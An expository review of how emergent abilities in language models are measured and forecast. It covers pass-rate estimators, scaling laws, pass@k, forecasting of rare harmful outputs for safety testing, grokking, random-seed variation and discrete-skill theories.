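Even when a question has only one correct answer, token probabilities don't give the pass rate directly, because the answer can be split into tokens in several ways. GPT-4's tokeniser has at least three ways to write "123".

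The estimate *r*/*K* has a flaw when *r* is small. With *r* = 1 and a true pass rate *P*, its average value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,P(1-P)^{k-1} = \frac{-P\ln P}{1-P}$$

which is always higher than *P*. Suppose *P* is 0.001 on every question. About one question in 1,000 passes on the first answer and gets an estimate of 100%. Those lucky questions alone bring the average up to 0.001, and all the others push it higher.

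| True pass rate | Average of 1/*K* (*r* = 1) | Times too high | Average of 2/*K* (*r* = 2) | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.256 | 2.6 | 0.165 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 4.7 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 6.9 | 0.0020 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00092 | 9.2 | 0.00020 | 2.0 |

Averaging over more questions reduces the noise but not this bias. With *r* = 1, the bias also flattens scaling curves, because it is largest for the weakest models. A hundredfold improvement in success rate, from 0.001 to 0.1, would look 37-fold.

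Leaving out the last answer, which always passes because sampling stops on the *r*th pass, corrects the estimate when *r* is at least 2. This gives (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), which *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) lists as the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance. It is still noisy when *r* is small, with a standard deviation about 2.4 times the true pass rate when *r* = 2 and that rate is 0.001. For *r* of 3 or more, the variance divided by *P*² stays below 1/(*r* − 2), so 27 passes are enough to keep the standard deviation within 20% of the true rate. With *r* = 1, the only unbiased estimate based on *K* is 1 if the first answer passes and 0 otherwise, which is the same as taking one sample.

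Hu and colleagues prove that *r*/*K* is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed *K* most probable. They are correct, but such estimates can be biased, which they do not mention. Some of their results may be unaffected. The pass rates they list for two HumanEval problems, such as 0.000625 and 0.796875, are all multiples of 1/1,600, and no whole number *K* makes 1/*K* or 2/*K* equal to 0.796875. They probably took 1,600 samples per problem there, which gives an unbiased estimate. The bias could matter more on the tasks with a cap of 100,000, where pass rates were lowest.

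Forecasts often use the logarithm of the pass rate, which needs a different correction. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, faced the same problem when fitting models of human behaviour, and explain it with a slot machine. After 100 losses in a row, the chance of winning could be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to play again, but it changes the logarithm enormously. Any fixed number of samples therefore gives a biased estimate of the logarithm. Sampling until the first success avoids the bias if one uses

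$$\widehat{\ln P} = -\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

If the first pass comes on the hundredth answer, this estimator gives −5.18, compared with −4.61 for the logarithm of 1/100. For a single question, its standard deviation never exceeds 1.28, a factor of 3.6 in the pass rate, however small that rate is. Because the estimator is unbiased, the errors shrink when averaged over many questions. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) gives the version for *r* of 2 or more, in which the sum starts at 1/*r*.

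### A scaling law for pass rates

Once Hu and colleagues could measure pass rates for small models, they could look for a trend. Their law relates the pass rate, PU, to the number of parameters, *N*. It has the same form as the mirage paper's formula for exact match, but with a separate constant *c*<sub>i</sub> for each token. The law assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than the others, that the loss on each of its tokens would fall to zero in a good enough model, and that all the tokens share an exponent, *a*.

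$$PU = \prod_i \exp\left(-c_i N^{-a}\right) = \exp\left(-cN^{-a}\right), \qquad c = \sum_i c_i$$

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line.

$$\ln(-\ln PU) = \ln c - a\ln N$$

If each tenfold increase in model size halves −ln PU, it replaces the pass rate with its square root. A model family's pass rate would then rise from 0.1% to 3.2%, then 18%, then 42%. An ordinary test might not detect the 0.1% pass rate, but with that score and the next one, a forecaster could draw the line and predict the rest.

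To test the law, the researchers trained two series of models, one only on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and other text. Each series had seven sizes, from 36 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the law to the six smaller sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rate of the largest model. They did this once with a single line for the whole benchmark and once with a separate curve for each question. For questions that small models almost never passed, the second method also used the loss on the reference answer.

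| Benchmark and series | True pass rate | One line for the benchmark | A curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (+9%) | 0.05987 (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval, mixed models | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (+21%) | 0.04402 (+3%) |
| Date Understanding, mixed models | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (+9%) | 0.00352 (+2%) |
| Emoji Movie, mixed models | 0.002608 | 0.002381 (−9%) | 0.003112 (+19%) |

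The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract must be partly luck. If the researchers took 1,600 samples per problem, random variation in the measured pass rate would probably be several times larger. On Emoji Movie, where a model must name a film from a row of emojis, the more elaborate method did worse than the single line.

The forecasts also extend only a short distance, to a model that has about 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times the compute. Still, predicting a pass rate of 0.3% to within a fifth is an achievement on Emoji Movie, which researchers had cited as an example of an emergent ability. With only one answer to each of the 41 questions, these models would most likely all have scored zero.

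### Improvement that speeds up

Some tasks did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-bench tasks in unnatural in-context learning, where the model must infer an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the tasks, ln(−ln PU) fell at an increasing rate as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models did not pass once in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

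The researchers call this pattern accelerated emergence. A straight line on their scale counts as normal growth, a line that levels off as slower growth, and a line that bends downward as accelerated emergence. Under accelerated emergence, a forecast from the smaller models will be too low even when the pass rate is measurable at every size and improves smoothly. GPT-3's two-digit addition also fits the definition, because its implied exponent rose with model size.

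A common explanation for sudden abilities is that the tasks require several steps, all of which have to succeed. The paper proves that this would produce the opposite pattern. If each step follows the law with its own exponent, then

$$\ln(-\ln PU) = \ln\left(\sum_i c_i N^{-a_i}\right)$$

and this curve can only level off or stay straight. At first the sum falls quickly because of the steps that improve fastest, but later the slowest step makes up most of it.

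Suppose a task has two steps, and −ln of the success rate starts at 10 for one and 2 for the other. Each tenfold increase in model size divides the first number by ten and the second by two. The totals for three successive sizes are 12, 2 and 0.6, so the improvement slows from a factor of 6 to a factor of 3.3. But the pass rates are 0.0006%, 14% and 55%, which would look like a sudden jump on an ordinary chart. Multi-step tasks can therefore explain why accuracy seems to jump, but not the acceleration that remains after taking logarithms twice, unless the steps themselves accelerate.

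Hu and colleagues prefer the explanation that a model contains several "circuits", or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. They borrowed the idea from research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later learns a general rule. If each circuit follows the law and the model performs as well as its best circuit, the curve bends downward, because the lowest of several straight lines forms a curve that gets steeper.

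Suppose again that models grow tenfold at each step. One circuit has values of −ln PU of 5, 4 and 3.2 in three successive models, while another has 50, 5 and 0.5. The better circuit in each model gives pass rates of 0.7%, 1.8% and 61%. Someone who saw only the first two models would extend the trend of the first circuit and predict about 4% for the third. They would miss the second circuit, because its pass rate in those two models was lower than the first circuit's.

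The evidence for this is thin. The researchers fitted a curve that blends two circuits, and it followed the data better than a straight line. But the curve has four adjustable numbers and the line has two, and they had at most seven model sizes to fit, with 20 questions per task. They did not look for circuits inside the models or use the curve to predict a larger one. They call their own validation "superficial" and say it remains unknown whether the hypothesis is true. The proof about multi-step tasks is much more secure, though it assumes that every step follows the law.

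### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI had already tried a similar forecast over a much larger gap. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models that had used at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions internally before training finished. The law was

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

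where *C* is training compute, *α* and *k* are constants, and the average runs over a set of problems *P*. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm because the pass rate on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale, while the average was more regular.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of samples. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report gives no error figures and plots only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. It says the other five predictions were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

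This is stronger evidence than the forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, because the gap was much larger and the prediction came before the result. But it only covers problems that small models could already solve occasionally. The 15 omitted problems would have been the best test of whether anyone can forecast an ability before the first success, but the "GPT-4 Technical Report" doesn't include GPT-4's results on them.

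The average logarithm also does not determine the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 10% each have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 1% and 100%, but the average pass rate is 10% for the first pair and about 50% for the second.

OpenAI did not publish the smaller models or their scores. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They took the logarithm of the average pass rate rather than the average of the logarithms, and added a floor to the formula. The models attempted 128 school maths problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder collection. The researchers then predicted the performance of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less, gradually raising the compute limit on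 the models they used.

On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only when they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the error in −ln of the pass rate was about 10%, so a true pass rate of 5% would be forecast as 3.7% or 6.7%. OpenAI forecast across a factor of 1,000, well outside this range, but it had selected its problems and trained its models specifically to scale predictably. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting from the probability of reference solutions. The constants in that formula stayed stable even with models trained on 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall.

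### Success over many attempts

Tiny pass rates matter in practice when someone can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a model with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 solves the problem 63% of the time in 10,000 attempts. This is useful if a program can pick out the correct answer, and worrying if the "success" is a harmful reply.

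The average pass rate on a benchmark is not enough to predict pass@*k*. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each question, it will solve about 63% of them within 100 attempts. If it always solves 1% of the questions and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 1% after 100 attempts. Forecasts therefore depend on how many questions have pass rates close to zero, and those rates are the hardest to measure.

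*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to predict pass@*k* for large *k*, using data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@*k* and *k*, and it sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method that modeled the distribution of pass rates gave forecasts that were too low for large *k*. The paper's own method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. It always makes the next attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, because another try at an easy problem adds almost no information.

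This method came closest to the true values across the models and datasets that Kazdan and colleagues tested. It assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to a model that learns from its failed attempts. Kazdan and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not check the method for pass rates below about 1 in 10,000. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law that combines repeated attempts with training compute.

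### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

A developer faces the same problem when testing whether a model is safe to release. A safety test might contain a thousand requests, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures in a large set of requests from a sample up to a thousand times smaller. Their forecasts cover what happens as a single finished model receives more requests, not as models get larger.

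The researchers first measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. This is a pass rate, with the harmful behaviour counted as a pass. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they take the ten highest and convert each into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores will rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit that line and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

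A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 requests has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth most dangerous has 1 in a million. From the tenth to the most dangerous, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

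For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that the model would respond to a request with one specific harmful text, which took less computation than sampling answers. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they then predicted the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

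| | Extreme-value method | Simpler method (log-normal) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must include some very large errors. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value method made far fewer of them. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the experiment needed at least a million answers.

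Even if each request carries little risk, the total risk can be high. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Later work has measured these probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that models which refuse a harmful request when asked once may comply after thousands of tries, and that repeated sampling can change which of two models looks safer. They sampled from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This method, called importance sampling, gave about the same estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Many probabilities are still too small to measure this way. *Estimating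 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

All these forecasts assume that the sample contains the same kinds of requests as real use. Suppose one request in 2,000 is of a kind that the model handles badly. A sample of 1,000 requests has about a 61% chance of containing none of that kind, while 100,000 real requests will contain about 50. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that the forecast in this case is too low by the gap between the worst rare failure and the worst ordinary one. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the requests change, and people who want harmful answers will change their requests until they get one.

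### When repeated sampling does not help

When pass rates are tiny, lucky guesses can outnumber real successes. The Emoji Movie task counted an answer as correct if it contained the film's title anywhere, and some titles are common words, such as *It*. Small and large models passed those questions about equally often. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the task's 50 questions for this reason, along with 3 of 50 date questions that a model could answer by copying from the text.

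On multiple-choice questions, correct guesses can't be removed from the results. It takes about 30,000 answers to show that a pass rate is 1 in 10,000 rather than zero, but about 75 million to show that it is 25.01% rather than 25%, because random variation is much larger around 25%. PassUntil therefore applies only to tasks where guessing almost never works. For multiple choice, researchers can calculate the probabilities of the options directly.

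Marking has to be automatic and extremely reliable. If a model's true pass rate is 1 in 100,000 and the marking program wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, the results will contain ten false passes for every real one. Unit tests for short programs can be reliable enough. Essays and research plans have no such test, and a language model judging them would need an error rate lower than the pass rate being measured.

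Lower pass rates take more compute to measure, because a model with pass rate *P* needs 1/*P* answers on average to get its first success. Generating 100,000 answers for each of 200 questions, at 500 tokens per answer, produces 10 billion tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the PassUntil experiments, that would take about a tenth of the compute used to train it. This is practical for small models and short answers, but not for tasks that take a large model hours.

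A score of zero is ambiguous no matter how many samples a researcher takes. Sampling from a model's full probability distribution gives every answer some chance of appearing, but that chance can be negligible. A model that chose uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10<sup>94</sup> attempts. After 100,000 failures, a researcher cannot tell that model from one with a pass rate of 1 in a million, although the second may be close to having the ability.

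## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Some jumps disappear under a finer metric, but others remain when researchers use answer probabilities or loss. Disputes about the remaining jumps often treat three questions as one: whether the change is sharp, whether it was predictable, and whether the model's internal method changed. A sharp change can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. Accelerated emergence is smooth, but forecasts from smaller models still fail to predict it. A model could also switch to a new method without much change in its score.

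*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a test for sharpness. If a continuous score, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, also jumps, all-or-nothing marking can't explain the jump. Researchers have a limited number of models and checkpoints, so they can show at most that nearly all of the change happened between two neighbouring ones.

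### A threshold in the loss

Most scaling curves plot scores against model size or training compute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against pre-training loss, the loss on the general text that a model learns from. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on about 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested intermediate checkpoints on 12 benchmarks.

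At the same loss, the three models had nearly the same scores. On eight benchmarks, the scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models' scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, the school maths problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so scores from random guessing would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, and a small early gain would have been visible.

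The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer rose above chance at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but only because the models were getting closer to the score of a uniform guess. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while a uniform guess scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. The models beat 0.75 only after the loss had fallen below the threshold.

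Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks whose jumps disappeared when the mirage paper used Brier scores. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score would otherwise be implausibly good. On that assumption, a uniform guess would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model beats it. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues are guessing how the scores were calculated, but their argument shows a real weakness in using the Brier score without marking the chance level.

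The four benchmarks are weaker evidence for a threshold than they appear. The researchers scored both sets of maths problems only by exact match, which could hide early progress. MMLU and C-Eval scores may have stayed at chance because the models had not yet learned to answer by letter, in which case the threshold would mark when they learned the format. However, scores on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the start. If the models answered RACE by letter too, the format cannot be the full explanation.

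### A bend or a jump

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a higher pre-training loss lack and models with a lower loss have. If *L* is the loss and *η* the threshold, then

$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *f* rises as the loss falls. The formula would allow a vertical jump at the threshold, but the measured scores start from chance and climb gradually. The curve therefore has a bend, which is a weaker finding than a jump.

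Developers can predict the bend only after some model has crossed the threshold, because the scores before it are flat and don't show where it lies. Models of different sizes follow the same curve, so a small model trained for long enough can reveal the threshold, and developers can then estimate when a larger model will reach it.

Even a good estimate of the threshold can leave a large uncertainty in model size, because loss falls so slowly. With a fixed amount of training data, and with *N*<sub>0</sub> as a constant, the power law for loss gives the size needed:

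$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Suppose the floor is 1.7, the exponent is 0.076 and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.3. A model would then need about 3 billion parameters to reach a threshold of 2.25, 11 billion to reach 2.20, and 44 billion to reach 2.15.

The threshold also applies only to one mixture of training text and one tokeniser, because changing either changes the loss. Even models with equal losses can have very different abilities. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened to two models after further training on different data.

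### The same model trained many times

A typical scaling curve has only one training run at each model size, so some of its jumps could be due to chance if identical models can turn out very differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first posted in February 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

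For one of their tasks, addition, the researchers trained models on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers with 40. They trained 200 models at each of many sizes, varying only the random seed. At many of those sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that could handle the longer sums and one for models that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

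An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a successful run always scores 90% and a failed one 0%.

| Relative model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 16 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily because larger models are more likely to succeed, although no single model scores between 0% and 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size will therefore see a sudden jump. The first success comes at size 4 or 8 in 58% of cases, but another developer using the same method may see it at a different size. About one in six developers will see a success at size 4 followed by a failure at size 8.

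Exact-match marking could have produced the clusters in this table, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error. They took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer to each test sum, then averaged over all the sums.

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\,\max_i\,\bigl[-\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\bigr]$$

Here *X* is the set of test sums and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th token. The two clusters remained. The researchers chose the worst token because an average can hide a single mistake that makes the answer wrong. If a model gives 39 of the correct digits a probability of 0.99 each and one a probability of 0.01, its average loss is only 0.12, but its chance of writing the whole answer correctly is below 1%. The worst-token loss is 4.6. This metric has no threshold, but it is almost as strict as exact match because the digit with the lowest probability determines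 the score.

The same paper has a second test that avoids this problem. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because the models did not produce valid answers. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at or above the chance level of 25%. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%.

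The clusters also appeared in the ordinary loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5%, the loss showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. The models' loss on general text had only one peak, so the split was specific to the task. But the split on MMLU was mainly between models that had relearned to give a valid answer and models that had not. Replacing part of a trained model is also a much smaller change than training a new one from scratch. These results are good evidence that learning an answer format can be all-or-nothing, but much weaker evidence that knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects arrives suddenly.

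In a third experiment, small models trained from scratch had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead will start with "Doesn't". Most three-layer models got about 70% right and applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, and most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had settled on the wrong rule.

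Success in these experiments seems to depend on a minimum capacity as well as on chance. On the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers. On a counting task, one-layer models of any width never handled sequences longer than those in training. The minimum capacity for a task can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so finding it takes many runs at each size, which is far too expensive for large language models.

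### Skills learned in discrete units

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for how models' loss could fall smoothly even if they acquire individual skills suddenly. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Larger models learn more of these skills, starting with the most useful. The loss looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

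*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−a</sup>, where *a* is greater than 1. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still pays for all the others, so

$$L - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-a} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-(a-1)}}{a-1}$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law with exponent *a* − 1. With *a* = 1.5, a model ten times larger has about a third as much remaining loss.

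The theory also makes a prediction about training time. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the time it takes to learn the *n*th skill is proportional to *n*<sup>a</sup>. The exponent for training steps is then (*a* − 1)/*a*, or 0.33 in the same example, compared with 0.5 for model size. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory usually gets the exponent for size right but underestimates the exponent for steps. A rival "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, predicts that the two exponents are equal. That seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

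The clearest demonstration uses artificial data. *Position* (2025) describes a network trained on many parity problems at once, some much more common than others. Its overall loss followed a power law even though it learned each problem abruptly.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same behaviour in real language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list, or working out which of two people in a sentence received something. For a single example, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two checkpoints. The timing of the rise varied with the seed, and it came earlier on average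 in larger models. On the string-repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

The researchers also found a cause inside the models. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the ability to repeat a string appeared, some heads had just changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the previous token or on the text to copy. When the researchers transferred only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with an ability to the checkpoint before it, they recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the model's method had changed, and no choice of metric could produce that result.

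The evidence for a sharp change is less complete, because the researchers plotted the probability of the correct token, not its logarithm. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have been invisible on that plot, so progress may have begun well before the jump. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually develop useful internal features while their performance stays poor, then suddenly master the task. If this is common, an ability can appear suddenly even when the features it depends on develop gradually.

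Baherwani and colleagues also found that performance on different examples of the same task jumped at different times. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of examples could therefore rise gradually even if every question had a sharp transition. The discrete-skill account predicts jumps on tasks that need one skill, or several learned at the same time, and smooth curves on tasks that need many skills learned at different times. Using it for forecasting would require knowing in advance which skills a task needs and how common they are in the training data.

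Nobody has a reliable way to do that for ordinary text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that researchers can identify the quanta only after training, and that the results often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise. The theory also usually treats skills as independent, whereas *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that models learn the parts of a task before the combination. That paper also lists explanations of smooth scaling that rely on the statistical structure of the data instead of discrete skills, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence for quanta. Sudden changes in individual abilities are better evidence, but so far they have been seen mostly in small models and simple tasks.

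### A break in the power law

Another account says that the power law itself changes partway along the curve. The loss on a task falls slowly up to some amount of compute and faster after it. A simple formula for one such break is

$$L - L_\infty = A\,C^{-\alpha}\left[1 + \left(\frac{C}{C_b}\right)^{1/s}\right]^{-\beta s}$$

where *C*<sub>b</sub> is the compute at the break. On logarithmic axes, the slope is −*α* well before the break and −(*α* + *β*) well after it, and *s* sets how gradual the change is.

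The value of *s* largely determines whether anyone could predict the break. If the exponent rises from 0.1 to 1.0, a gradual break with *s* = 1 has raised it to 0.18 at a tenth of the compute where the break occurs, which careful measurements might detect. A sharper break with *s* = 0.3 has raised it only to 0.1004 at that point, which no realistic experiment could distinguish from a straight line.

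GPT-3's two-digit addition looks like a break because its implied exponent rose so steeply, but a break in the loss itself would be stronger evidence. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment from 2025 that comes close to showing one. The researchers mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how well models memorised the facts. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. A similar transition occurred as model size increased, and both transitions also appeared in the validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training.

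The proposed explanation is that training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever lowers the total loss most. A small model gains more from learning common patterns on the web than from memorising rare biographies, but past a certain size, the biographies become the better use of extra capacity. The broken power law doesn't itself explain the break. With enough breaks, it can fit almost any curve, whether the cause is limited capacity, a newly learned skill or a changing share of successful runs, so it doesn't compete directly with the discrete-skill account.

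### Delayed generalisation and phase transitions

The most studied sudden change in small networks is grokking, or delayed generalisation. The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network trained repeatedly on some of the possible sums soon memorises them but fails on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises rapidly. By then, its internal representation has changed from one suited to memorising individual sums to a regular, wave-like one that works for all of them.

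This account predicts that the timing depends heavily on how the network is trained. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites recent work that supports this, including a finding that optimisation and regularisation matter more than the network's design. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights throughout training, seems to push a network from the memorised solution towards the general one.

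Grokking is an imperfect analogy for emergent abilities in language models, because it begins after a network has fitted its training examples, whereas language models usually see most of their text only once. When Du and colleagues trained their models, 93% of the documents never repeated. A language model could still memorise a narrow part of its data, such as simple sums, while having much left to learn from the rest. Berti and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment that produced grokking on questions requiring several real-world facts, after the researchers added facts to the training data. The experiment shows that grokking can occur outside artificial arithmetic, but not that it caused the jumps in large models.

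Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, like water freezing. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this comparison with a method from physics in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. In a true phase transition, the change gets sharper as the system grows, and curves for different sizes cross near the same point. A steep curve at one size is not enough to show a phase transition, because gradual changes can look steep too.

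The researchers kept the network fixed and increased the number of hours on the clock. For each clock size, they varied the share of possible sums in the training data, with 50 seeds per setting. They measured how strongly the network's internal representations were concentrated in a few directions, which avoids accuracy thresholds. The change became sharper on larger clocks, and the curves crossed when the training data contained about 40% of the sums. The peak in random variation between runs also grew with clock size, without levelling off as it would in a gradual change.

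This evidence for a sharp change inside a network is unusually careful, but it rules out only one simple formula for a gradual change. It also concerns the amount of training data rather than model size. Unlike the runs in the seed experiments, these runs did not split into two clusters. Bi and colleagues say the type of transition is unresolved. Other researchers disagree about the underlying physics. For example, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking to a change in the effective dimension of the training updates.

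Some other claims of phase transitions are much weaker. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Partway through training, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and other word statistics changed around the same time. The training and validation losses showed no transition. Hong and Hong describe their measures as continuous, but they calculated them from text in which the model always wrote its most probable next character. A tiny change in probability can change that character, and one wrong character can make a whole word incorrect. Their results are therefore what one would expect if the model improved gradually and these all-or-nothing steps made the change look sudden.

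### How far the evidence reaches

The strongest evidence against widespread sharp transitions comes from comparing many finished models. Berti and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the classic flat line followed by a sudden rise. Scores changed continuously with model size, and on some benchmarks the largest models did worse.

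But the analysis fitted curves that are smooth by design to models that differed in data and training as well as size. If each family jumps at a different size, the combined curve will be gradual, as the average over seeds is. The result is good evidence that size alone does not determine when an ability appears, but weak evidence about whether the change was sharp in any one model.

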